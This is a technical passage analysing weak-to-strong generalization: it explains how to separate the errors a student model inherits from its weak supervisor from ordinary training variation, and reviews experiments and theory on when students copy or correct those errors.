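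The first two controls can give different results for the same error. Suppose the strong model gets a question wrong before finetuning, the ceiling model gets it right, and the student repeats the supervisor's wrong answer. The weak labels did not introduce this error, but true labels would have removed it. It therefore counts as inherited relative to finetuning on true labels, but not relative to no finetuning. PGR compares the student with a model trained on true labels, so the ceiling comparison is the natural one for explaining a student's PGR.

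### The eight-cell table

Adding the ceiling model's result to each row of the record splits each of the four cells in two. Here is an example with 1,000 yes/no questions:

| Weak supervisor | Ceiling model | Questions | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 230 | 100 | 130 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Right | Right | 670 | 650 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 15 | 15 |

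The supervisor scores 70%, the student 77.5% and the ceiling model 90%, so PGR is 0.375. The student repeats 190 of the supervisor's errors and makes 35 new ones.

The ceiling model avoided 130 of the 190 repeated errors, so the student may have inherited these from the supervisor. It failed on the other 60, which suggests that those questions are hard for the strong model even with true labels. The ceiling model also avoided 20 of the 35 new errors, so the weak labels may have caused those. Weak labels can cause an error even on a question that the supervisor got right, because the supervisor's mistakes on other questions can teach the student a bad rule. For example, if the supervisor often labelled long film reviews as positive when they weren't, the student might misjudge a long negative review that the supervisor got right.

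The student corrected 110 of the 300 weak errors in the table (37%). The ceiling model, trained on true labels, got 230 of them right (77%), so the student's correction rate was a little under half the ceiling's.

A simpler comparison counts each model's errors without considering which individual questions the ceiling model got right. On the 300 questions that the supervisor got wrong, the student made 190 errors and the ceiling model 70, a difference of 120. On the other 700, the student made 35 errors and the ceiling model 30, a difference of only 5, even though 20 of the student's new errors are candidates for harm. The total difference of 125 errors is the 12.5-point accuracy gap between the two models.

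If the record also includes the strong model's answers before finetuning, researchers can divide the 130 candidates further. Suppose the strong model had already answered 50 of them wrong. On the other 80, it switched from a right answer to the supervisor's wrong one. Those 80 are the best evidence of harm, because both controls got them right.

When questions have more than two possible answers, the ceiling model's error is an alternative explanation for the student's error only if both models give the *same* wrong answer. If the supervisor and student both choose B and the ceiling model chooses C, the question is hard for the strong model, but that doesn't explain why the student chose B.

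### Twelve model pairs on fifteen tasks

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports a student's accuracy on each of the four groups of questions. The researchers used four weak models with about one to three billion parameters and three strong ones with seven to nine billion, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They turned each multiple-choice question into a yes/no item using one randomly chosen wrong option. Each of the 15 tasks had up to 10,000 training questions, split at random into two halves, and 5,000 test questions.

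The supervisor and the ceiling model trained on the first half with true labels, and the student trained on the second half with weak labels. The researchers used the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which adds two terms:

Loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the weak label + α × mismatch with the student's own yes/no answer

The weight α grows during the first part of training. Students trained without the second term would probably repeat more errors.

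These are the average accuracies over all 180 combinations of task and model pair:

| Model | Accuracy | Gain over the initial strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model before training on weak labels | 75.1% | |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 |
| Student | 82.5% | +7.4 |
| Ceiling model | 86.3% | +11.2 |
| Supervisor or ceiling model right | 89.2% | +14.1 |

The last row describes a hypothetical model that is right whenever the supervisor or the ceiling model is right. The paper proposes it as a better estimate of what a student could achieve, on the grounds that the supervisor has some knowledge that the strong model lacks.

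The table is also enough to work out the size of each group. For example, the supervisor alone is right on 89.2 − 86.3 = 2.9% of the test questions. Adding the student's average accuracy in each group gives:

| Weak supervisor | Ceiling model | Share of test questions | Student accuracy, test | Student accuracy, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76.3% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.0% | 71.9% | 56% |
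| Right | Wrong | 2.9% | 42.2% | 59% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.8% | 12.2% | 8.8% |

The 71.9% is the paper's main evidence for *elicitation*, the idea that weak labels draw out knowledge the strong model already has. The supervisor was wrong on these questions, so the student cannot have copied the right answers from it. The figure ranged from 67.9% to 77.2% across the 12 pairs. The paper attributes the 42.2% (range 34.9% to 50.2%) to *complementary knowledge*, knowledge that passed from the supervisor to the student.

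The researchers trained the ceiling model on the first half of the data to make the last column possible. Neither the supervisor nor the ceiling model had seen the second half, so the student's training questions can be sorted into the same four groups. Where only the ceiling model was right, the student repeated 44% of the supervisor's errors on training questions and 28% on test questions. The 16-point difference is presumably due to memorised labels. Where only the supervisor was right, the student's accuracy fell from 59% on training questions to 42.2% on test questions. In both groups, the student's answers were closer to the ceiling model's on test questions than on training questions.

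Multiplying each group's share by the student's accuracy on that group gives a rough eight-cell table, which the paper does not include. Per 1,000 test questions, the student would repeat about 28 errors that the ceiling model avoided and about 95 that it also made. Only about 23% of the repeated errors would be candidates for inheritance, compared with 68% in the invented example. The products are approximate because the group sizes vary between tasks. They imply an accuracy of 83.9%, but the average was 82.5%, so the table is missing about 14 errors per 1,000 questions. Even if all 14 were repeated errors that the ceiling model avoided, the candidates would still be less than a third of the repeated errors.

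That share may also be too low because the supervisor and the ceiling model trained on the same examples. Any peculiarities of that half of the data could have led both to the same errors. A ceiling model trained on the student's half might have avoided some of them.

The researchers also tested whether gains are larger when the supervisor and the strong model make different errors. Before training the student, they measured the two models' similarity with CAPA, the chance-corrected agreement score. The more similar the models were, the less the student gained over its initial accuracy, and this correlation was strong (r = −0.85). It was much weaker after they controlled for the initial accuracy gap between the two models (r = −0.35, p < 0.01). Much of the raw correlation therefore arises because a strong model gains more when it starts further behind its supervisor.

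Even the weaker correlation is less certain than its p-value suggests. The researchers found that similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between model pairs, so the 180 results behave more like 15 independent observations. They also say they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without harming its abilities.

The study excluded three smaller weak models whose labels reduced the strong model's accuracy on some tasks, because those models were less accurate than the strong model was initially. This is reasonable when studying gains, but it removes the cases in which weak labels clearly did harm, so we can't use the averages to judge how often inheritance is a serious problem.

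### Can the 42.2% come only from the supervisor?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* states that the student's right answers in this group can only come from the supervisor's knowledge, since the ceiling model was wrong. This doesn't follow, because a student can get a yes/no question right in other ways.

One explanation is luck. A student that guessed would get 50%, which is more than 42.2%, but guessing is a poor model of what students do, because where both the supervisor and the ceiling model were wrong, the student was right only 12.2% of the time. The paper treats that 12% as roughly the chance level, citing as support that 10–11% of predictions changed when the researchers retrained models with true labels on the other half of the data. If 12% were the right baseline, the remaining 30 points would be good evidence that the student gained knowledge from the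 supervisor.

But changed predictions don't occur equally often in every group. If two ceiling models have the same accuracy and disagree on 11% of yes/no questions, each is right on half of those, or 5.5% of the test. The first ceiling model is wrong on 13.7% of the test, so the second would be right on 5.5/13.7 = 40% of the first one's errors without training on any weak labels. Its accuracy would probably be even higher on the errors where the supervisor was right, since those questions are likely to be easier than the ones every model got wrong. On this estimate, retraining alone could account for the whole 42.2%.

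The estimate depends heavily on how often retraining changes a model's predictions. The researchers retrained both weak and strong models, and the strong models' predictions may change less. If two ceiling models disagreed on only 6% of the questions, the second would get 22% of the first one's errors right.

The same arithmetic weakens the case for the higher ceiling of 89.2%. Two equally accurate ceiling models that disagree on 11% of the questions would have at least one right answer on 86.3 + 5.5 = 91.8% of the test. Combining any two imperfect models this way raises the total, so the rise is not evidence that the weaker one has special knowledge.

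The student may also have been giving the right answer before it was trained on weak labels. The strong model scored 75.1% at that point, and training on true labels probably turned some of its right answers into wrong ones. If the student merely kept those right answers, it did not need the supervisor for them. The same objection applies to the 71.9%. Those right answers didn't come from the supervisor, but if the strong model was already giving them, the weak labels may not have drawn them out.

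Two baselines would settle most of this. Both are accuracies on the questions where the supervisor was right and the first ceiling model wrong:

- the accuracy of the strong model before training on weak labels;
- the accuracy of a second ceiling model, trained with true labels on the student's half of the data.

If the second ceiling model got 40% of these questions right, the student's 42.2% would be hardly any evidence that it gained knowledge from the supervisor. If both baselines got around 15%, the evidence would be strong.

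A stricter test is to train another student on labels from the first ceiling model. Like the original student, it would learn from imperfect labels on the second half of the data, but the weak supervisor would have no influence on those labels. If the original student did better than this one on these questions, the advantage would probably come from the supervisor's knowledge.

### How much two training runs differ

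Research on model updates provides the best figures for ordinary variation, because it counts negative flips between models that all trained on true labels. The last column gives the relative negative flip rate, which would be 100% if the two models' errors were unrelated. The values for ResNet-152 and the three text datasets are calculated from the published accuracies:

| Models and data | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Negative flips | Relative rate |
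|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 78.3% | 78.3% | 5.2% | 31% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.8% | 69.7% | 6.4% | 30% |
| Finetuned image classifier, iNaturalist | 59.3% | 58.9% | 7.8% | 32% |
| RoBERTa, MASSIVE | 81.8% | 83.4% | 3.3% | 24% |
| RoBERTa, Banking77 | 82.8% | 86.2% | 3.0% | 26% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 85.0% | 88.0% | 3.4% | 33% |

The image results come from Yan and colleagues. The third row is the closest to weak-to-strong training, because both classifiers started from the same pretrained weights. The classifiers' errors were still no more alike than those of models trained from scratch.

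The text results come from *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023). They finetuned the language model RoBERTa to classify requests to a voice assistant, questions to a bank and news articles, then finetuned it again from the same pretrained weights with more data. The figures are averages over ten seeds. The two models in each pair differ in their data as well as their seeds, so comparing them doesn't isolate run-to-run variation.

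Robustness to attack, like accuracy, can improve overall while getting worse on some individual inputs. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, studied images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Newer classifiers that resisted such attacks better on average were still fooled on some images where every attack on the older classifier had failed.

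The relative rate is between 24% and 33% in all six rows of the table. For the 12 weak-to-strong pairs, the rough eight-cell counts give about 38 new errors per 1,000 questions, a relative rate of about 27%. So the students made about as many new errors as you would expect when comparing two models trained separately on true labels. This is consistent with ordinary variation being the main cause, although weak labels could produce the same total.

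Two techniques reduce this variation. One is an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained models whose outputs are averaged. Yan and colleagues replaced each ResNet-18 with an ensemble of 16, and negative flips fell from 6.44% to 1.70%. Part of the drop came from higher accuracy, since the error rate fell from about 30% to 26%, but the relative rate also fell, from 30% to 9%. As they added more models, accuracy soon stopped improving while negative flips continued to fall. Many new errors therefore seem to depend on random variation between training runs.

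The other technique is distillation, with the old model as the teacher. Ordinary distillation reduced the negative flips between two ResNet-18s to 3.90%. Positive flips also fell, to 3.02%, as calculated from the net-gain identity. On the text datasets, Schumann and colleagues started from the old model's weights and used distillation to reduce negative flips to 1.5–1.7%, with about the same accuracy as ordinary retraining.

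Training on weak labels is a kind of distillation, so it should make the student more likely to give its supervisor's right answers as well as its wrong ones. But the models in these studies also trained on true labels, which a weakly supervised student doesn't have. A relative rate of 30% can therefore help check whether a result is plausible, but it should not replace a second training run.

Schumann and colleagues reduced negative flips further, to between 0.6% and 0.9%, by averaging the weights of 16 new models and then moving the result part of the way back towards the old model's weights. Accuracy was at most 0.8 points lower than with ordinary retraining. The second step won't work with a small supervisor and a larger student, because their weights don't match up. Researchers could still average the weights of several students trained with different seeds. In Schumann and colleagues'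 experiments, averaging alone reduced negative flips and raised accuracy, but using more than four models added little benefit.

A model's uncertainty does not reliably identify the unstable answers. Yan and colleagues estimated uncertainty with an ensemble and found that negative flips had relatively high uncertainty, but so did many other images. Dropping uncertain questions from the table would therefore remove many stable answers along with the accidental errors.

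### Subtracting the baseline

To estimate how many candidates are due to ordinary variation, researchers can train a second ceiling model on the student's examples, with true labels and a new seed, and count its errors in the same four groups. Suppose this second model also scores 90% in the invented example:

| Weak supervisor | First ceiling model | Questions | Student wrong | Second ceiling model wrong | Difference |
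|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 230 | 130 | 20 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 70 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Right | Right | 670 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 15 | 22 | −7 |

Variation between runs would explain about 20 of the 130 repeated errors that were candidates for inheritance, leaving 110. It would also explain about 8 of the 20 new errors that were candidates, leaving 12.

In the second row, relying on the first ceiling model alone leads to the opposite mistake, which is blaming the weak labels for too few errors. That model failed on all 70 questions, so the student's 60 errors looked unavoidable. The second ceiling model got 20 of the questions right and the student only 10, so the weak labels probably caused about 10 of the student's errors here too. In the last row, which is the group behind the 42.2%, the student made seven fewer errors than the second ceiling model.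 Those seven of 30 questions, or 23 percentage points, are the most that one could credit to the supervisor's knowledge in this example.

The differences add up to 120 on the questions the supervisor got wrong and 5 on those it got right. Comparing the student with the first ceiling model alone gave the same totals, because both ceiling models made the same number of errors within each set of questions. Someone who only wants the net harm done by weak labels can therefore compare error totals without sorting by ceiling result. The second run is needed to estimate how many individual candidates are likely to be genuine.

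The counts of new errors are still small. The student made 20 and the second ceiling model made 8, a difference of 12. If no question appears in both sets, the standard error of the difference is about √28 = 5.3. The 95% margin is then about 10 questions either way, so the true excess could be anywhere from 2 to 22. The excess of 110 repeated errors is much more certain, with a margin of at most 24.

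Training several students and several ceiling models gives better estimates, because researchers can average each count over runs. They can also look at single questions. If five students all repeat the supervisor's error and five ceiling models all get the question right, chance is an unlikely explanation. If every model had an even chance of getting the question right, this pattern would occur only once in 1,024 cases. If only one student in five repeats the error, it is much harder to say that the weak labels caused it.

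Comparing the student with a ceiling model measures the total effect of imperfect labels, including any general damage from noisy training. To test whether the student inherited *this* supervisor's errors, researchers can train the same strong model on a different supervisor's labels. Suppose the first student repeats 190 of supervisor A's 300 errors, and a student of the equally accurate supervisor B makes 140 of those 300. The extra 50 are evidence of an effect specific to A's labels. The number of inherited errors is probably higher, because when A and B make the same mistake, both students can inherit it and the comparison shows no difference. The experiment with 12 model pairs already allows this control, since each strong model was trained on labels from four different supervisors.

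## What experiments show about when students copy or correct

Few experiments include all the controls needed to separate inherited errors from errors the student would have made anyway. But many change one thing at a time, such as the size of the student or the kind of mistake in the weak labels, and their results show when repeated errors become more or less common.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, which are also among the earliest. They measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor, separately for cases where the supervisor was right and cases where it was wrong. On tasks with two possible answers, these measurements give the new-error and imitation rates.

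### Larger students repeat fewer errors

With plain finetuning on weak labels, inherited errors often outnumbered new ones on every task and at every model size. But larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller students, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong, so the correction rate rose with student size on the language tasks.

This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger model has more capacity to fit any labels it trains on, including wrong ones. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with little finetuning data. Earlier research on distillation found that students often fail to match a teacher's predictions even when they have the capacity to.

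A simpler possible explanation is that larger models know more of the answers from pretraining, so they would correctly answer more of the questions the supervisor got wrong, whatever labels they trained on. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the imitation rate falls faster with model size among students than among ceiling models.

Larger students also agreed less with their supervisors on chess puzzles, but a chess student can replace one wrong move with another, so lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean more corrections. With the smallest supervisors, accuracy barely changed with student size. If agreement still fell in those cases, the larger students were either making different mistakes from the supervisor or adding about as many new errors as they corrected.

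Finetuning on labels from very weak supervisors left some large chess students solving fewer puzzles than the same pretrained model did without finetuning. Smaller steps between models helped. The weakest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, with two intermediate sizes before the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. In preliminary tests, the same procedure helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

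### Mixing the student's answers into the labels

Training with the auxiliary confidence loss is equivalent to changing the label that the student trains on:

Training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own yes/no answer

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, but the student currently predicts "no", which counts as 0. For the largest students, Burns and colleagues raised α, the weight on the student's own answer, to 0.75, which gives a target of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. This target is below 0.5, so training makes the student more confident in "no" despite the weak label. For other students α rose to 0.5, which would give a target of 0.4. In both cases α rose from zero to its maximum over the first fifth of training, so the student first learned the task from almost unaltered weak labels.

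The method changes the target in the same way whichever model is right. The changed target helps preserve the student's correction if the true answer is "no", but encourages a new error if it is "yes". The method should therefore work best when the student is usually right where the two models disagree. This may be why it helped most when the student was far larger than its supervisor and made results slightly worse for small students.

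The confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student. It also significantly reduced students' agreement with their supervisors, mainly because students repeated fewer of the supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues show this in plots but do not state the rates.

PGR does set a lower limit on the correction rate, because the net gain, C − N, can never exceed C:

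Correction rate ≥ PGR × (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy) / (1 − weak accuracy)

On a dataset where the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling model 90%, a PGR of 25% requires the student to correct at least 19% of the weak errors, and a PGR of 80% requires at least 60%. The student may have corrected more in either case if it also made new errors.

Reducing imitation does not always make students more accurate. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students agreed with the supervisor less, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. On a yes/no task, lower agreement at the same accuracy means that corrected and new errors have risen by equal amounts. The researchers also tried several standard ways of restricting what a model can learn in finetuning, including stronger weight decay and dropout. They found no significant improvement, although they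 did not tune these methods thoroughly.

### Correction first, copying later

The cells also change during training. In reward modelling, the student's accuracy usually rose throughout training when it was close in size to its supervisor. When the size gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the student had seen all its training data once. The student could not have been memorising repeated examples, so it was probably learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that also applied to new questions.

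Burns and colleagues estimated how much continued training hurt the student by finding the point in training when it scored highest against the true answers. On the language tasks, performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 15 percentage points higher at that point than at the end of training, and about 10 points higher than at the point they would have picked using weak labels alone. In reward modelling, stopping at the best point gained around 5 points.

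On language tasks with a large gap between supervisor and student, the best checkpoint beat the one picked with weak labels by about 15 points under plain finetuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss therefore seems to prevent much of the copying that happens late in training.

Stopping training when true accuracy peaks is not a usable method, because it requires the true labels that weak supervision is supposed to do without. Measuring the gains at that peak also slightly overstates them, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. Held-out weak labels are a poor guide to when to stop, because a student matches them better when it starts copying its supervisor's errors.

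If agreement rises while accuracy falls on a yes/no task, the formulas for rebuilding the table show that corrected errors must fall and repeated errors must rise. New errors can go either way. In this invented example, the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling model 90%:

| | Best moment | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Student accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| Agreement | 82% | 89% |
| Corrected errors (C) | 14% | 9% |
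| New errors (N) | 4% | 2% |
| Repeated errors (R) | 16% | 21% |
| PGR | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Late in training, the student went back to the supervisor's wrong answer on 5% of the questions. It also went back to the supervisor's right answer on 2%, which removed half of its new errors. A developer who cared mainly about new errors might prefer the later version, even though its PGR is 15 points lower.

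### Discarding doubtful labels

Another way to prevent copying is to remove wrong labels before training. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tried this on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. Their method has two stages:

1. The weak supervisor answers each training question ten times. Its most common answer becomes the weak label, and the share of the ten answers that match it becomes the confidence. The strong model trains only on questions above a chosen confidence threshold.
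2. The resulting student answers the discarded questions, again ten times each. Its confident answers join the training set, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on everything.

With DeepSeek 7B supervising DeepSeek 67B, both stages helped:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K PGR | MATH accuracy | MATH PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | 62.4% | 51% | 16.8% | 66% |
| Stage 1 | 71.1% | 83% | 21.2% | 120% |
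| Stage 2 | 72.9% | 90% | 21.8% | 127% |

The accuracies and PGRs on GSM8K imply that the supervisor scored about 48.4%, so without filtering the student corrected at least 27% of the supervisor's errors. This minimum rises to 44% after the first stage and 48% after the second. Shi and colleagues report accuracy and PGR but not agreement, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from additional corrections and how much from fewer new errors.

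Their largest improvement, a rise in PGR on GSM8K from 7% to 121% with Llama 3 8B supervising Llama 3 70B, is less impressive than it looks because the supervisor and the ceiling model were only about 5.6 points apart. The student answered about 15 more of the 1,319 test questions correctly than the ceiling model, and this was the best result from several thresholds. The MATH results for the Llama pair contain an error. PGR should rise by the same amount for every point of accuracy, but it rose by 4.8 points in the first stage and 7.1 in the second.

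Raising the confidence threshold made the remaining labels more accurate, but student accuracy rose only up to a point and then fell. The filter also discarded hard questions. The average difficulty of the training questions dropped from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

Even perfect labels may not make up for a lack of hard questions in the training data. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with true labels, the models improved on the test as a whole, but on hard puzzles they did no better than without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Burns and colleagues also trained students on only the 5–20% of examples where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70–80%.

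The second stage of Shi and colleagues' method restores some of the hard questions, but it still needs a filter. When they added all the student's answers to the Llama training set for GSM8K, accuracy fell at three of the four thresholds they tested and stayed the same at the fourth. A likely reason is that the student's own mistakes became training labels for the next model.

### Errors with a pattern are easier to copy

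Burns and colleagues varied a supervisor's mistakes while keeping their number fixed. They showed that equally accurate supervisors can make mistakes that differ in how easily a student learns them.

In the simplest experiment, they took a language model's internal representation of questions from SciQ, a science dataset, and trained linear classifiers on it. A classifier that uses only some of the features in this representation can serve as the weak supervisor for one that uses more. The student can then reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000. The results depended heavily on the source of the errors:

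| Errors in the weak labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Mistakes of a classifier with fewer features | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| The same number of random flips | Much more accurate than its labels |
| Mistakes of a 300-feature classifier, plus random flips | About as accurate as the 300-feature classifier |

In the last row, the student filtered out the random flips that the researchers had added to the classifier's labels, but it did only slightly better than the classifier itself. The simplest interpretation is that it learned most of the classifier's own mistakes.

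Random flips are easy to filter out because nothing about a question predicts whether its label was flipped. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, about 70% of the labels in any large group of similar questions are still right. If the questions in each group share the same true answer, a student that learns the majority answer for each group will be right. But a classifier's mistakes tend to cluster on similar questions, so the majority answer for a group can be wrong.

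Even when the weak supervisor's errors were perfectly imitable, the student did not imitate the supervisor perfectly. Its agreement with the supervisor was well above the supervisor's accuracy but below 100%. Burns and colleagues attribute this to limited data and to light regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights.

They then returned to finetuned language models and made sets of weak labels by flipping true answers in five ways: at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest questions, on those where the ceiling model was least confident, and on those where it was most confidently correct. Each set had as many wrong labels as a real weak supervisor would produce.

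Results varied widely between these sets of labels even though all had the same accuracy. With randomly flipped labels, students often kept improving throughout training. With a real supervisor's labels, they often improved first and then learned the supervisor's errors. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students began to overfit much sooner, probably because length is a simple cue.

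Burns and colleagues plot results for the two sets based on the ceiling model's confidence but don't discuss them separately. These sets could help in studying inheritance. If the ceiling model is confidently correct on every question with a wrong label, the questions' difficulty for the strong model cannot explain why a student repeats those errors. Wrong labels are harder to interpret on questions where the ceiling model is unsure, since it may get some of those wrong too.

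In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt giving the weak supervisor's opinion that the answer was correct or incorrect, then asked what the student thought. The student could match the weak labels just by repeating that opinion. With plain finetuning, average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. The confidence loss raised it to only 0.046 (± 0.108), compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks, although it still helped considerably on several tasks.

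When the supervisor's answer is in the prompt, copying is by far the most likely explanation for a PGR near zero, though such a result doesn't prove it. The test is artificial, since a student normally has to work out what its supervisor would say. It still matters because future models may be able to predict people's mistakes very well, and their training could then resemble this test more than the ordinary experiments.

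### Why a stable student corrects errors

Lang and colleagues' expansion theory explains how training on weak labels can itself lead a student to reject some of them. Consider two negative film reviews, "An incredible waste of two hours" and "A horrible waste of two hours". The rule in their experiment labels the first positive, because it contains "incredible", and the second negative. The reviews are neighbours, since one paraphrases the other. The argument then runs as follows:

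1. A stable student gives both reviews the same answer.
2. Their weak labels differ, so it must disagree with one of them.
3. If it answers "positive", it repeats the error on the first review and makes a new error on the second. If it answers "negative", it corrects the first and keeps the right answer on the second.
4. Training favours the answer that contradicts fewer weak labels. If correctly labelled neighbours outnumber mislabelled ones, that answer is "negative".

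Suppose the rule labels 80 of 100 negative reviews correctly and 20 wrongly, and each mislabelled review has four correctly labelled neighbours of its own. In each group of five, answering "positive" contradicts four labels, while answering "negative" contradicts only one. The stable student that fits the labels best therefore answers "negative" for all 100 reviews, contradicting the 20 wrong labels and making no errors.

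Now suppose that ten of the mislabelled reviews have no correctly labelled neighbours, and each of the other ten has eight. The student can fit the ten isolated wrong labels without contradicting any correct ones. It repeats those ten errors and corrects the other ten, so its correction rate is 50%.

The expansion number *c* measures this difference. In the first example, each group contains 5% of the correctly labelled reviews and 5% of the mislabelled ones, so *c* is 1. In the second, a group contains 10% of the correctly labelled reviews and 5% of the mislabelled ones, so *c* is 0.5. A stable student's correction rate is at least *c* times (1 − new-error rate), which is 50% in the second example.

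### The bound and its assumptions

To turn this limit into a bound on the student's error, let *w* be the weak error and *d* the disagreement within one class. Since N = *d* − C, we can remove N from the limit and solve for C:

C ≥ *cw*(1 − *w* − *d*) / (1 − *w* − *cw*)

The identity for two possible answers then gives the student's error:

Student error = *w* + *d* − 2C

For negative reviews in Lang and colleagues' experiment, *w* is 0.11, *d* is 0.12 and *c* is 0.848. The student must correct errors on at least 9.0% of these reviews, so its error can be at most 0.11 + 0.12 − 0.18 = 5%. The measured error was 4%. For positive reviews, *w* is 0.33, *d* is 0.29 and *c* is 0.497, so the student must correct errors on at least 12.3% of the reviews, and its error can be at most 37%. This limit is above the rule's error of 33%, so the theory does not guarantee that the student improves on the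 rule. The student's measured error was 35%.

These limits match the values that Lang and colleagues report from the tighter version of their theorem. They rest on three assumptions:

- The rule mislabels fewer than half of the reviews in the class.
- Expansion holds for every sufficiently large set of right answers that a student of this type could give stably. "Sufficiently large" means more than a share *q* of the correctly labelled reviews.
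- The share of reviews on which the student contradicts the weak label or is unstable is at most 1 − *q* − *w*.

The calculation above also assumes that the student is stable on every review. If it were unstable on 10% of them, the theorem's limit on its error would rise from 5% to about 7% for negative reviews and from 37% to about 44% for positive ones.

Earlier theories required a student to give all of a point's neighbours the same answer, at least for most points. Lang and colleagues relax this so that a few neighbours may get a different answer. If a review's random neighbour gets a different answer 1% of the time on average, then at most 10% of the reviews can differ from more than 10% of their neighbours. But expansion then has to hold even when some of the links between neighbours are removed.

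Datasets rarely contain two paraphrases of the same review, so the researchers used language models to generate the neighbours needed to check the theory on real text. For each mislabelled review, they had GPT-4 rewrite a sentence to include the word that would trigger the right label.

Stability depends on the kind of student. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that just counts words could learn to look only for "incredible" and "horrible". It would fit every weak label perfectly and repeat every error, because replacing one of those words with the other would change its answer. The student in their experiment was instead a linear classifier trained on representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that gives similar representations to texts with similar meanings.

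The same reasoning applies to reviews that contain neither word and so have no weak label. If a student has learned from labelled neighbours, its answers should carry over to these reviews too. The student's error on them was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones.

Lang and colleagues suggest looking for students that fit the weak labels well while remaining as stable as possible. Burns and colleagues had already tried something similar by having students rephrase their training questions and penalizing them for answering the two versions differently. This brought no improvement on the language datasets they tested. The result shows that encouraging stability is not enough on its own, but it doesn't refute the theory, since their students may already have been stable, or the mislabelled questions may have had too few correctly labelled neighbours.

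### Questions that contain both easy and hard patterns

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) build on this theory in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* to study which training questions help a student correct errors. They assume that some questions contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, and some contain a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use. The weak supervisor is fairly reliable whenever the easy pattern is present and very unreliable otherwise.

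Questions with both patterns are the useful ones because the supervisor labels them correctly using the easy pattern, and the student can learn from those labels what the hard pattern means. The student can then answer questions that contain only the hard pattern, where the supervisor usually fails. For example, a film review that contains the word "horrible" and heavy sarcasm could help a student recognise sarcasm in reviews without such an obvious word.

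The bound for questions with only the hard pattern is again the weak error plus the disagreement, minus twice the minimum share of corrections. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 50% of these questions, the student disagrees with it on 45%, and *c* is 0.8. Suppose also that the student is stable and disagrees with 5% of the right labels on questions containing both patterns. The student must then correct errors on at least 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 38% of the hard-only questions, so its error is at most 0.50 + 0.45 − 0.76 = 19%.

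Shin and colleagues also varied how many questions in a synthetic dataset contained both the easy and the hard pattern. As the number grew, the student's accuracy rose sharply and approached that of a model trained on true labels. With very few such questions, the student struggled to learn the hard pattern and could get worse at using the easy one. This is one way weak labels could cause new errors on questions the supervisor finds easy.

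It also suggests a more careful way to filter labels. Discarding questions on which the supervisor has low confidence mostly removes those with only the hard pattern, whose labels are unreliable anyway. But a strict threshold could also remove questions with both patterns. Shin and colleagues propose identifying these as questions that the supervisor answers with high confidence but whose representations resemble those of low-confidence questions.

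### Which errors pass to the student in linear models

In linear regression, researchers can follow each component of a supervisor's error through training, although there are no right or wrong answers to count. A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. If some of the supervisor's coefficients are wrong, researchers can check which of those errors the student picks up.

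In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse a student that learns a supervisor's numerical predictions by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the student's coefficients after each example. They divide the student's error into three parts: error from a mismatch between the two models' features, noise passed on from the supervisor, and error from the student's incomplete training.

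Their account is called *spectral* because it separates the data into directions according to how much the examples vary along each. Gradient descent learns quickly where there is a lot of variation and slowly where there is little. In a simplified version with a constant step size, the share of the supervisor's coefficient that the student has picked up after *n* steps is, on average,

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

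where *s* is the step size times the variance in that direction. After 100 steps, the share is over 99% if *s* is 0.05 but about 10% if *s* is 0.001. A supervisor's mistake in the first direction would pass to the student almost completely, while most of a mistake in the second would not. Wu and colleagues describe the student as a filter that removes noise left over from the supervisor's training.

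However, training does not separate the noise in a coefficient from the rest. If the supervisor has learned something true in a slow direction, the student misses most of that too. As training continues, the student also copies more of the supervisor's mistakes. After 2,000 steps, it has learned 86% of the coefficient in the slow direction. This resembles the early improvement and later copying in the language experiments, although finetuned language models may behave this way for other reasons.

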